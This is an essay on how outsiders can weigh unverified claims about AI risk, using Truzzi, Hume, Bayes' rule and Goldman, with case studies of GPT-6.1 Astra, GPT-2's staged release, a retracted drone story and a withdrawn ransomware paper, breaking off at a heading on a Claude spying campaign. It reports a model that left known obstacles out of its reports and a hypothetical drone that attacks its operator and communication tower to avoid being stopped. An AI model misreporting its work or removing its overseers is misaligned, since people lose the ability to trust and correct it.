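# Principled scepticism toward unverified claims about AI risk

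## Withholding belief, disbelieving, and judging a report

Principled scepticism toward unverified claims about AI risk means believing such claims only as far as the available evidence supports them, while being ready to say what further evidence would change one's mind. It is needed because AI companies test their systems in private, and the public mostly learns the results from the companies, their employees, or reporters who have spoken to either. Outsiders, meaning people who cannot inspect the model, data or records behind a claim, have to rely on what others tell them. Philosophers call this testimony and have long debated when to accept it.

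On 28 September 2026, for example, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quoted Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised tasks and on how it told users about its work. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, Jain told the Wall Street Journal that the model had done worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, but the newspaper did not say which two.

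Readers could not check the September account themselves because they did not have the model, the tests or the transcripts. The word used in the headlines, "deceptive", can describe anything from a model that leaves a failed step out of its summary to one that hides its actions on purpose. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra with a system card, which is a developer's own report on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model omits known obstacles from its reports more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra did. This makes the September account slightly more credible, but the finding is also OpenAI's own claim and concerns a different model.

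### Three attitudes and the burden of proof

A reader may believe Jain's statement, disbelieve it, or withhold belief. To disbelieve it is to hold that the model behaved no worse than its predecessor and that OpenAI is mistaken or is misleading the public. To withhold belief is to hold neither that the statement is true nor that it is false. People confuse disbelieving with withholding belief because both involve not accepting the claim, and in arguments about AI, people who do either are called "sceptics".

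The sociologist Marcello Truzzi objected to that confusion in *On Pseudo-Skepticism*, a 1987 essay about the investigation of paranormal claims. According to Psi Encyclopedia's *Marcello Truzzi*, he helped found the Committee for the Scientific Investigation of Claims of the Paranormal in 1976 and edited the first two issues of its journal, then resigned and started his own. He complained about critics who called themselves sceptics but argued as deniers. On his account, scepticism is doubt, so someone who says that a claim is not proved has made no rival claim and "has no burden to prove anything". Someone who says that the claim is false, or that a particular error explains the result, has made a rival claim and must support it with evidence. They may need a great deal of evidence if their explanation is itself strange.

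Truzzi's main example is an experiment on psychic powers in which a critic discovers that the subject had a chance to cheat. The discovery weakens the experiment, usually so much that it should convince nobody, but it does not establish that the subject cheated. Truzzi thought too many critics drew that conclusion anyway, without investigating. He allowed that it is sometimes reasonable, as when the subject is a known cheat. He also criticised believers who seized on anything left unexplained and acted as if critics had to refute every scrap of evidence ever offered.

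People may also be tempted to move from withholding belief to disbelieving when they judge claims about AI. Serazio (2026) argued in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that warnings of extinction can also advertise the technology's power. If so, companies have a motive to exaggerate, which, like the subject's chance to cheat, is a reason to give their claims less weight. A critic who says that OpenAI invented the Astra result to build interest in its next model goes further, making a claim about what happened inside the company with no more access to its records than anyone else has.

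Withholding belief can be too comfortable. "Not proved" is a judgment about the evidence, so anyone who says it should have looked at the available evidence. A person who sets a standard that no result could meet can say "not proved" forever, and is effectively a denier. A reader who withholds belief about Astra should be able to name a finding that would settle the matter, such as the results that outside assessors got when they ran the two evaluations themselves.

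### Hume and Sagan

Nobody can withhold belief from every claim until it is proven, because people take most of what they know on the word of others. David Hume's *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748) gives the classic account of how much to trust such testimony. Hume argued that people trust witnesses only because they have found that reports usually match the facts, so their trust should depend on that experience. They should trust witnesses less when they contradict one another, are few or of doubtful character, have an interest in what they claim, or speak with hesitation or too much insistence. They should also be less trusting when the reported event is of a kind that rarely happens, because their experience of how the world works then conflicts with their experience of honest witnesses.

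Hume concluded from this that no testimony can establish a miracle unless "its falsehood would be more miraculous" than the event. When someone tells him that a dead man has come back to life, he weighs the probability that the speaker is lying or deceived against the probability that it happened, and rejects whichever would be the greater miracle.

Claims about AI seldom describe miracles in Hume's sense of violations of the laws of nature. They are more like his example of the Indian prince who refused to believe travellers' first accounts of frost. Hume wrote that the prince "reasoned justly", because freezing bore so little analogy to anything he had seen. But Hume added in a note that people who have lived only in hot countries have never observed water in a Russian winter, and so "cannot reasonably be positive" about what it does there. The prince was therefore right to demand strong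 testimony, but would have been wrong to declare that the travellers were lying. Someone who has never worked with AI companies' in-house systems is in a similar position, and could also reason well and still be wrong, as the prince was about ice.

The astronomer Carl Sagan gave the idea its popular form: "Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence." Mullins (2015), in *extraordinary claims extraordinary evidence*, traced this wording to the Washington Post of 16 December 1977. Truzzi was already using a version with "proof" instead of "evidence", and Loxton (2012), in *Wonderful Phenomena Demand Wonderful Evidence*, notes that Truzzi explicitly linked it to Hume on miracles. People now quote the line mostly to end a conversation, but Sagan used it more patiently. In *Broca's Brain* (1979), he sided with those who would judge each issue on its merits, and just before the line he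 wrote that the extraordinary "should certainly be pursued".

### The rule in numbers

Sagan never said how much evidence counts as extraordinary. Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, supplies a measure. It works on credences, a credence being how probable a person takes a claim to be, from 0 to 1. In its odds form the rule is a single multiplication:

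odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The odds are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing this evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

Hume's test then compares two products. The first is the probability that the event happened, multiplied by the probability that someone would report it if it had. The second is the probability that it did not happen, multiplied by the probability that someone would report it anyway. The testimony makes the event more likely than not only when the first product is larger. Most of Hume's grounds for distrust, such as interest and bad character, raise the probability of a report when nothing happened, as does people's enjoyment of passing on astonishing news. Hume spoke of subtracting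 the weaker evidence from the stronger, and the multiplication is a modern reconstruction. On the same reading, Sagan's "extraordinary claim" is one with very low starting odds, and "extraordinary evidence" is evidence with a likelihood ratio large enough to make up for them. A claim that starts at odds of 1 to 99 needs a ratio of 99 to reach an even chance.

Suppose a laboratory announces that its unreleased model can do a particular dangerous thing, and a reader begins with a credence of 1 per cent in the claim. The figures are illustrative. If the claim is true, the laboratory would make the report with probability 0.9. If it is false, the laboratory would still make it with probability 0.3, through honest error, a badly designed test or a wish to impress. The likelihood ratio is 3, so the odds go from 1:99 to 3:99 and the reader's credence rises to about 3 per cent. An independent check,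 meaning a test by someone who neither made the claim nor gains from the result, then favours the claim with a likelihood ratio of 20. The odds become 60:99, a credence of about 38 per cent.

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 such claims are true. Laboratories report 90 of the true claims and 2,970 of the 9,900 false ones, so only 90 of the 3,060 reported claims are true. If an outside checker then confirms 80 per cent of the true reported claims and 4 per cent of the false ones (a ratio of 20), 72 true claims and about 119 false ones remain. A company's statement and a favourable outside test are both respectable evidence, but a claim supported by both is still more likely to be false than true.

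The two likelihood ratios can be multiplied only if the check provides independent evidence. A checker who reuses the laboratory's faulty test will repeat its mistake, and the second ratio shrinks toward 1. Under Bayes' rule, missing evidence also counts against a claim, to the extent that someone whose claim was true would have published that evidence.

### Who sets the starting figure

Everything in the example hangs on the 1 per cent, which Bayesians call the prior. Keeping the same report and the same check, and changing only the prior, gives these results:

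| Credence before the report | After the report (ratio 3) | After the check as well (ratio 20) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 6% |
| 1% | 3% | 38% |
| 10% | 25% | 87% |
| 30% | 56% | 96% |

Two people can agree on how honest the laboratory is and how good the checker is, yet reach probabilities of 6 per cent and 87 per cent because they started with different priors. Both results can be consistent with Bayes' rule.

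The word "extraordinary" does not help in choosing a row, because a claim can be startling without being improbable. An essay published by IAI, arguing against Sagan's rule, uses the example of Julius Caesar's last breath. The atmosphere has about ten thousand billion billion times the volume of a breath, so once Caesar's last breath had mixed evenly through it, every breathful of air contained about one of its molecules. Nitrogen stays in the air for a very long time, so everyone alive inhales some of that breath every minute. The conclusion sounds absurd but follows from textbook chemistry and a division. A Bayesian can accept the example and say that the claim was never improbable for anyone who had done the calculation. Some people who fear AI think their conclusion is similar, surprising at first but hard to avoid after working through the steps. An outsider who has not worked through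 them cannot tell whether it is.

One common proposal is to start from what most people think. In *Epistemics*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) applied Sagan's rule to effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of them hold that humanity faces a very high risk of catastrophe. Thorstad argued that they must give "many excellent reasons" for such claims, because most observers regard the claims as extraordinary. Showing that the claims are physically possible, or that a few considerations favour them, is not enough, on his view.

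Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejects this deference to common opinion. He criticises what he calls modest epistemology, the view that people should hesitate to trust their own reasoning when others disagree. According to Thorstad, his main example was monetary policy. Yudkowsky had concluded from reading economics blogs that the Bank of Japan was costing its country trillions of dollars by keeping money too tight, and he thought the growth that followed the bank's change of course in 2013 had proved him right. Thorstad replied that the official figures show no clear break in the trend, and that even Scott Sumner, the blogger Yudkowsky had relied on, found "trillions" excessive. Thorstad accepted that Yudkowsky may have been right that money was too tight.

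The episode does not settle the general question, since one bad example of independent reasoning does not discredit all of it. But Yudkowsky's advice is of limited use to an outsider, because it applies to reasoning people have done themselves. An outsider who adopts the conclusion without doing the reasoning is still relying on testimony.

An outsider can look for a base rate, the share of similar claims that have turned out true, but the result depends largely on which claims count as similar, and reasonable people will disagree about that. The prior for a new alarm about an AI model should be tiny if the alarm belongs with predictions of the end of the world, but high if it belongs with announcements that this year's model can do something last year's could not.

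Someone with a credence of 3 per cent thinks the claim is almost certainly false, which is disbelief rather than withheld belief, and should be able to defend the 1 per cent prior behind that figure. Truzzi's agnostic is better described as someone with no good reason to pick one row of the table over its neighbours. If the prior could be anything from 0.1 to 10 per cent, the credence is somewhere between 0.3 and 25 per cent after the report, and between 6 and 87 per cent after the check. A person in that position has learned a good deal but still has no good grounds for accepting or rejecting the claim.

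### Which experts to believe

Readers who cannot judge a claim may still be able to judge the people who make it. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice can choose between two experts who contradict each other, without first becoming an expert. He listed five kinds of evidence:

- the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against their rivals;
- agreement from other experts;
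- appraisals of the experts by people able to judge them, including formal credentials;
- the experts' interests and biases;
- their track records.

The arguments are of limited help to a novice, who cannot assess many of the premises. Goldman thought that a novice can still learn something from how a debate goes. If one expert answers every point and the other answers none, that is some evidence that the first knows more. Quick, fluent delivery is much weaker evidence, since coaching can produce it. OpenAI gave its conclusion about GPT-6.1 Astra but withheld the reasoning behind it, so there was no debate for a novice to follow.

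Goldman illustrated the influence of interests with a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. With AI, it is harder to tell whether a speaker's interests favour overstating the risk or understating it. OpenAI gave up a product launch, and people tend to believe a statement more readily when it goes against the speaker's interests. But Serazio suggests that alarm sells, which would give a company a motive to raise it. Goldman also worried about interests that a whole field shares, because practitioners who need funding may habitually oversell their evidence to outsiders, and a novice who asks a second practitioner will hear the same overselling. That worry applies to researchers who study AI's dangers for a living as much as to companies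 that sell AI.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of the five, because novices can eventually check some claims they couldn't judge at first. His example is an eclipse over Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. Ordinary people in 2000 could only guess whether it would happen, but anyone standing in the street that day will know. If an astronomer keeps getting such things right, a novice can see that the astronomer evidently has some method, even without understanding it. People who warn about AI can build a track record in the same way if they give a date and describe what everyone would see.

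Agreement is the kind of evidence that people reach for first, and it misleads most easily. Goldman imagined a guru whose disciples believe whatever he believes, and pointed out that a thousand disciples add nothing to the guru. The odds form of Bayes' rule shows why. When a second expert agrees with a first, the combined likelihood ratio is the ratio for the first expert multiplied by this fraction:

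P(second agrees, given that the first believes it and it is true) ÷ P(second agrees, given that the first believes it and it is false)

A disciple agrees with the guru whether or not the claim is true, so both probabilities are 1, their ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. The same is true of someone who agrees with the guru 80 per cent of the time, regardless of whether the guru is right. Agreement counts as evidence when the second person would have been less likely to agree if the claim were false, either because they had separate evidence or because they checked the first expert's reasons for faults. In the worked example, three independent reports with a ratio of 3 each would raise the credence from 1 per cent to about 21 per cent, whereas three copies of one report would raise it only to 3 per cent.

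The coverage of Astra is a clear case of copying. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* and the Free Press Journal article both relay the Wall Street Journal's reporting, which relies heavily on Jain, so a reader who has seen all three has little more than one witness's account. A later, more alarming report is harder to assess because its sources are unnamed. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*, the news site Axios cited more than two dozen sources in November 2026 for the claim that staff at OpenAI and its rival Anthropic consider some unreleased models too dangerous to release. A reader cannot tell whether these employees had each watched a model mislead its testers, which would be very strong evidence, or had heard about the same few tests, which would add little to the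 accounts of the people who ran them.

The same objection applies to credentials, because Goldman regarded a degree or a post as a form of agreement by the experts who conferred it. A small group of experts who reached their view separately can outweigh a larger group that took its view from a few leaders. Goldman called his own conclusion "decidedly mixed", and it is reasonable to be more pessimistic than he was, because telling a real rebuttal from an evasion, or whether two laboratories' tests share a flaw, can take the expertise that the novice lacks.

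### Believing and taking precautions

A reader who withholds belief still has to decide what to do, and the decision depends on the potential losses as well as the reader's credence. Suppose the claim, if true, means a loss of 1,000 units, and a precaution that uses 2 units would halve it. At a credence of 3 per cent, the expected loss is 30 units. The precaution saves 15 of them and uses 2, so it is worth taking even though the claim is probably false. It would be worth taking at any credence above 0.4 per cent. Of the four readers in the table, only the one who began at 0.1 per cent should decline the precaution after hearing the report, and only by a narrow margin.

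A more expensive precaution needs a higher probability to justify it. If the same halving cost 50 units, it would be worthwhile only at a probability above 10 per cent, so it would not be justified after the laboratory's report alone but would be if the independent check confirmed that report. The value of the check can be calculated before anyone runs it. On the figures above, it would confirm about 6 reports in 100, and the 50-unit precaution would bring a net gain of about 139 units in each of those cases. That averages between 8 and 9 units per report, so someone who doubts the claim should be willing to pay up to that much to have it tested.

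This reasoning can be abused. Claiming that the threatened loss is a thousand times bigger does not justify a thousand times the precaution, because the size of the loss is part of the claim and needs its own evidence. Precautions also have drawbacks that their advocates may leave out. Withholding a model deprives its would-be users of whatever good it would have done, and Rai quoted Jain as saying that with safety "there's a trade-off".

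A company may shelve a model because it thinks a danger is possible and the delay acceptable, without believing that the danger is real. A government may pass a law for similar reasons. Precautions are therefore weaker evidence of belief than observers tend to assume.

### Considered scepticism

Considered scepticism differs from withholding belief for want of evidence. A considered sceptic doubts a claim, knows the main arguments for it, and can say where they fail. Goldman's weaker sense of "expert" fits such a person well, since it requires extensive knowledge of a field's existing evidence and arguments, and of what prominent researchers think of them, but does not require being right about the field's main questions. Considered sceptics may disbelieve a claim or merely be unconvinced by it, and only surveys can show how many of the people who doubt AI's dangers are considered sceptics.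 An outsider can say "I have not seen the tests" and stop there, but a considered sceptic who says that an argument fails at its third step has made a claim and, by Truzzi's rule, has to support it.

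## GPT-2, the language model first held back as dangerous (2019)

People who doubt AI companies' warnings about their own products often cite GPT-2, a language model that continues a text by predicting one word at a time. OpenAI announced it on 14 February 2019 but withheld the full version for fear of misuse. The company released that version nine months later, and no catastrophe followed. Many sceptics have since concluded that AI developers raise false alarms.

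### The announcement and the headlines

OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), was tentative about the danger. The company wrote that it could "imagine" people using such models to produce misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and automate abuse, spam and phishing, but it did not estimate how likely these uses were. It published a small version of GPT-2 and withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. It called the decision an experiment and wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It expected that other researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped the delay would limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss when such systems should be public.

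The words "too dangerous to release" appear nowhere in that text, but news coverage soon focused on them. The Gradient's essay *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* noted a "flurry of media coverage" about AI research becoming too dangerous to release. The Guardian ran the headline "AI Can Write Just Like Me. Brace for the Robot Apocalypse", which RubicOnline (2026) recalled with some amusement. When OpenAI released the full model, The Verge ran the headline *OpenAI has published the text-generating AI it said was too dangerous* (2019).

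That paraphrase turns a tentative judgment into a firm one and omits OpenAI's admission that it might be wrong. It has some basis, since a company that withholds a model over malicious uses evidently sees some danger in releasing it. Later writers have mostly repeated the stronger version. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* (2026) puts "too dangerous to release" in quotation marks as OpenAI's own declaration.

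### What outsiders could check in February

OpenAI published specific test scores in a technical paper released with the announcement. On LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, GPT-2 got 63 per cent right. The previous record was 59 per cent, and people score above 95. Outsiders could also read samples of the model's writing, though OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that it had picked them by hand. It said that GPT-2 wrote something reasonable about half the time on familiar subjects such as Brexit, did worse on technical ones, and sometimes described fires burning under water. Anyone with the skill could run the small version, but it had only about 8 per cent of the full model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, so its output could not show how well the full model wrote.

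An outsider could therefore form a fair idea of what GPT-2 did, but little of this evidence showed whether people would misuse it. OpenAI did not claim any private knowledge of what spammers and propagandists planned to do with the model, and its staff were largely guessing too. Outsiders were at less of a disadvantage than they would be with GPT-6.1 Astra, where the company had test results that nobody else could see.

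Some readers withheld judgment at the time. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) appeared the day after the announcement on the website of fast.ai, a group that had built an earlier language model. It took no position on whether OpenAI should have released GPT-2, but set out the case for release because few people had yet argued it carefully. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the company, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make and that researchers should weigh misuse before they publish.

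### Nine months of staged release

In May 2019 OpenAI adopted a "staged release". It would publish increasingly large versions, with time between them to study the effects, and share the biggest ones early with selected partners. Researchers at Cornell University, a partner, asked people to rate the credibility of text from three of the four versions on a 10-point scale.

| Release | Parameters | Share of full size | Credibility score |
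|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February 2019 | 124 million | 8% | not given |
| May 2019 | 355 million | 23% | 6.07 |
| August 2019 | 774 million | 50% | 6.72 |
| 5 November 2019 | 1.5 billion | 100% | 6.91 |

(OpenAI at first gave the two smallest sizes as 117 and 345 million.)

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had built their own versions of GPT-2. Nobody had yet published one at full size. Hugging Face, a company that develops language software, and a team from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and the University of Washington had followed OpenAI's example by adopting staged releases, although nobody could make them do so.

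Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter copy and put it online before OpenAI released the original. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues stressed that the students had no experience of language modelling. The students adapted the code of Grover, the Allen Institute team's model, and gathered web pages by following links from the discussion site Reddit, as OpenAI had done. Google provided the computing, which they valued at about $50,000. Their model performed similarly to GPT-2 on most of the text-prediction tests. It was not an exact copy, because OpenAI had not published every detail of its method and the students had tried but failed to contact its researchers.

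According to Analytics India Magazine's *OpenAI’s Strategy Questioned As Grad Students Recreate The Infamous GPT-2*, the students insisted they meant to show that such work did not require an elite laboratory. They also argued that withholding large language models made it harder to catch fakes, because the models were then the best tools for recognising machine-written text. And if two beginners could build one, they reasoned, so could many others, so OpenAI's delay offered little protection.

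OpenAI released the full model on 5 November (Synced, 2019). Although other developers had already released larger models, OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule so that the field would have one complete staged release to learn from.

### How convincing the text was, and who misused it

Some evidence supported the fear that GPT-2 could fool readers. In another study from Cornell, 72 per cent of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real New York Times articles. A person had periodically picked which samples the readers saw, to imitate a real disinformation campaign. The 72 per cent therefore measures GPT-2 working with a human editor. A propagandist would probably use the model that way, but the figure overstates what it could do unattended.

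The scores in the table weaken the case for holding back the largest version. Going from 355 to 774 million parameters raised the credibility score by 0.65, while doubling the size again added only 0.19. OpenAI cited this small gain as a reason for the final release.

Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies demonstrated that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to their purposes. They fine-tuned the model, training it further on chosen texts, and got it to write propaganda for white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism. OpenAI had come across some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but in November it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

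That report came out on the day of the full release, so it could not cover later use of OpenAI's full model. It covered nine months with the smaller versions and a shorter period with the students' copy. OpenAI also conceded that it could not know of every threat, and machine-written text is hard to spot. OpenAI's own detector caught GPT-2's output about 95 per cent of the time, but the company had estimated in August that a useful detector would need to be at least 99.9 per cent accurate. If 100 of 10,000 articles are machine-written, a detector that catches 95 of them but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest will flag 590 articles, 495 of them written by people.

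The lack of reported misuse is good evidence that GPT-2 did not produce a flood of fake news large enough to swamp social media, since people would probably have noticed one even without a detector. It is poor evidence against smaller-scale misuse, because a few propagandists who used GPT-2 to draft posts and then edited them might well have gone unnoticed.

### Possible, likely, and worth a delay

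"GPT-2 was dangerous" can mean that misuse was possible, that misuse was likely, or that the risk justified delaying its release, and the evidence bears differently on each claim.

OpenAI stated plainly that GPT-2 could be misused, and nothing that happened later refutes this. The Middlebury experiment confirmed it for propaganda. But saying that misuse is possible is a weak claim, since people can misuse a word processor too.

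The aftermath of GPT-2's release is evidence against the fear that serious misuse was likely. The Decoder wrote in 2026 that the feared harms "never materialized", and anyone who confidently expected a wave of machine-written fakes from GPT-2 was wrong. It is harder to say that OpenAI was wrong, because it never gave a probability. Its defenders can say that it predicted nothing, but its critics can fairly answer that a warning no outcome could contradict gave the public very little information.

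Whether the delay was worthwhile depends on how much harm it could prevent as well as how likely the harm was. The earlier precaution, which used 2 units to halve a possible loss of 1,000, was worth taking at any probability above 0.4 per cent. If determined people can easily get a similar model elsewhere, a delay that also uses 2 units might avert only a hundredth of the loss, and would then be worthwhile only at a probability above 20 per cent. The replication therefore weakens the case for delay more than the absence of reported misuse does. The engineer Chip Huyen, quoted by The Decoder, said in 2019 that staged release had not been particularly useful for GPT-2 because the work was so easy to replicate, but that it might be useful as a precedent.

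OpenAI had expected others to replicate the model and claimed only that delaying its release would gain time. The delay lasted several months, during which partners measured how credible the text was and tested detectors. It disadvantaged researchers without access to the full model, and people in the field never agreed on whether the benefits justified this. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) records that the staged release of GPT-2 set off a debate and that some researchers still recommended the method.

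### The argument from past false alarms

In *The revenge of Claude Mythos* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus sceptically described a seven-year-old routine: "Scare, hype, release. And repeat." He was writing after Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, had withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview and then released a version with safeguards. Marcus pointed out that Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, all now at Anthropic, had helped write the GPT-2 announcement.

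The comparison is relevant even though the companies are different, because some of the people are the same, and a person's record is evidence about that person's next warning, as Goldman held for experts in general. But the pattern of announcing a model, withholding it and later releasing it is weaker evidence than Marcus suggests. A company that exaggerates danger for publicity will follow this pattern, but so will one that is honestly worried, uses the delay to test the model and add safeguards, and then judges the remaining risk acceptable. To tell them apart, an outsider would need to know what the company found during the delay and whether the safeguards work.

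Defenders of the 2019 decision reply that taking a precaution does not mean predicting harm, just as someone who fits a smoke alarm does not expect a fire that night. The people involved still dispute the company's reasoning. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, reported that Miles Brundage, who co-wrote the announcement, accused OpenAI of "rewriting history" in its new account of how it had approached the launch.

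The reply is sound for a single case. A developer who delays every model with a 10 per cent chance of causing serious harm should expect nine in ten to cause none. One model causing no serious harm is almost no evidence against the 10 per cent estimate, since the probability of that outcome is 0.9 if the developer is right and close to 1 if the danger is imaginary. But if the developer gave the same warning about 30 unrelated models and none caused serious harm, outsiders could reasonably conclude that the estimates were too high, because the chance of that result would be about 4 per cent if they were right. Developers who want to use this defence should publish their probabilities beforehand.

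The record contains far fewer than 30 cases. According to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*, no major developer had deemed a system too dangerous for the public between GPT-2 and Mythos. One disappointing alarm should still lower a reader's trust somewhat. In the earlier example, the laboratory had a 0.3 probability of reporting a dangerous ability that its model lacked. Suppose a reader raises that figure to 0.45 because of GPT-2. The likelihood ratio falls from 3 to 2, and a reader who began at 1 per cent ends at 2 per cent instead of 3. An independent check with a ratio of 20 would change the credence far more than this history does, raising it to about 29 per cent, compared with 38 per cent under the original figure.

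The subject of the warning matters as well. GPT-2's fluent text did not bring a wave of fakes in 2019, but that has little bearing on whether a model seven years later can break into computers. The Decoder itself drew this contrast, because Anthropic backed its decision with specific software flaws that it said Mythos had found. The Economist's article on Mythos, reprinted in Mint as *How dangerous is Mythos, Anthropic’s new AI model?*, also mentioned GPT-2 but concluded that Dario Amodei's warnings "should not be dismissed".

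Sceptics can go wrong by relying on the GPT-2 precedent. In July 2026 a German commentary, summarised by AInauten, cited GPT-2 as a reason to doubt OpenAI's story of a runaway hacking agent, but the attack turned out to be real. The commentary was right that talk of danger can impress investors, but OpenAI had that motive whether or not the attack had happened.

Clark has become more guarded about acting on such forecasts. In remarks that Willison (2024) quoted, he wrote that it is hard to know how severe the effects of a future risk will be, and that this is "a big problem" for anyone who uses imagined risks to justify present policy. He warned that governments seldom give back powers. He still supported one request from the GPT-2 announcement, that governments monitor AI's effects on society more systematically.

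## Three alarming reports published without their evidence (2023–2025)

People who doubted OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 could eventually run the model and judge it. Between 2023 and 2025, three other reports described events that outsiders could not reproduce: a military drone that killed its operator in a simulation, a surge of ransomware attacks that used AI, and a spying campaign that an AI system largely carried out. Each report came from people with relevant standing but appeared without supporting records, so readers who saw only the headlines had little reason to trust one more than another. The drone simulation never happened, the publisher withdrew the ransomware report, and the account of the spying campaign remains unconfirmed.

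### The drone that killed its operator

Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference on air combat, held at the society's London headquarters on 23 and 24 May 2023. The society published Robinson and Bridgewater's account of the talks, *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*. According to its original text, Hamilton described "one simulated test" of a drone that had to find and destroy anti-aircraft missile sites, with a human making the final decision on each strike. In his account, training had taught the drone to prefer destroying the sites, so when the operator forbade a strike, it attacked the operator. Aviacionline quoted a further part of the story, in which the drone destroyed the communication tower that the operator used to give it orders.

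On 1 June The Guardian (2023) reported this as "a virtual test staged by the US military", and DroneXL (2023) attributed it to "official statements". Both relied on one man's talk. The key passage, which Willison (2023) copied out that day, did not give the test's date, name the software or identify anyone who had seen it run.

The society corrected its account on 2 June, after Hamilton told its magazine that he "misspoke" and that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military. "We've never run that experiment," he said in the correction, which Daily Kos' *AI Drone Operator Frags Its Commanding Officer* reproduced. He added that the air force had not tested any armed AI in this way, even in simulation. Business2Community reported that the air force also denied that the test had taken place.

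Hamilton's word was the only evidence for the test, and he took it back. A suspicious reader might wonder whether the air force made him retract a true story. Its denial is weak evidence that the test never happened, since it might well have denied an embarrassing test that was real. But nobody produced any other evidence that the test took place.

Hamilton also said that nobody would need to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible. Readers can judge that argument without trusting him. A system rewarded only for destroying targets gains by removing anyone who forbids a strike, if it can identify that person and is able to attack them. A real test would have shown that an existing system had done this, which was the alarming part of the story. Readers who withheld belief in that part had to wait only a day for the correction.

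### The 80 per cent ransomware figure

Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, a working paper by Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues dated 10 April 2025, stated that in 2023 and 2024 "AI drives 80% of the ransomware attacks". Two of the four authors were from MIT's business school, Sloan, and the other two worked for Safe Security, a company that sells AI-based tools for managing cyber risk.

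The paper counted 2,811 attacks and attributed 2,272 of them, or 80.83 per cent, to "AI-enabled" groups. This is a much weaker claim than the one in its summary. The paper named eight such groups, whose totals add up to exactly 2,272, so it must have counted every attack by those groups, whether or not AI played any part.

The supposed total for all recorded ransomware attacks, 2,811, is also the sum of the 2024 figures for just ten groups, which a later table calls the "top 10 AI associated" groups. The sample therefore seems to have included no attacks by anyone else. The well-known percentage is the share of these attacks carried out by eight of the ten groups. The other two, Play and Medusa, are also on the paper's own list of groups associated with AI, and counting them would have raised the result to 100 per cent.

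The authors did not publish their dataset or any criteria for classifying a group as "AI-enabled". For LockBit, the group with the most attacks, they cited an advisory from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. Gooding (2025) reported that none of the CISA advisories cited in the paper mentions AI. For Akira, with 314 attacks, they cited an article whose title described the group as "poised" to launch AI-driven attacks in 2025, which is a forecast, not evidence about 2024. Anyone with the paper could have added up the tables and checked the footnotes.

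In late October 2025 security researchers publicly criticised the paper. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, called it "absolutely ridiculous" and objected that it relabelled ordinary gangs as users of AI without proof. He pointed out that some had been operating before the generative AI boom. Gooding noted that the paper listed Emotet as AI-powered malware, though the authorities had dismantled it years earlier, and that the paper's advice to "embrace AI in cyber risk management" matched Safe Security's marketing. Marcus Hutchins, another well-known researcher, mocked the paper's methods, according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*.

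By 5 November MIT had taken the paper down and, according to Techzine, had promised a revised version. MIT Sloan also edited its article on the subject, Church's *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*, and added a note that it had removed references to a working paper "that is being updated following recent reviews".

The withdrawal did not show how much ransomware uses AI. Beaumont criticised the method and also wrote, "Generative AI ransomware is not a thing," in a post quoted in Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*. By Truzzi's rule, this rival claim needs its own evidence. Beaumont had some from his job investigating break-ins. He wrote that serious investigators keep finding the same causes, such as stolen passwords and devices that nobody had updated. Gooding found a similar picture in the 2025 reports of Verizon, a telecoms company, and ENISA, the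 European Union's cybersecurity agency. ENISA described criminals using AI to write deceptive emails and clone voices, but the only malware it knew of with AI inside came from researchers' demonstrations.

These findings are strong evidence against the claim that AI was running most ransomware attacks from start to finish, since investigators would probably have noticed. They are weaker evidence against more modest uses, because investigators often cannot tell whether a chatbot drafted a deceptive email.

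### A spying campaign run through Claude

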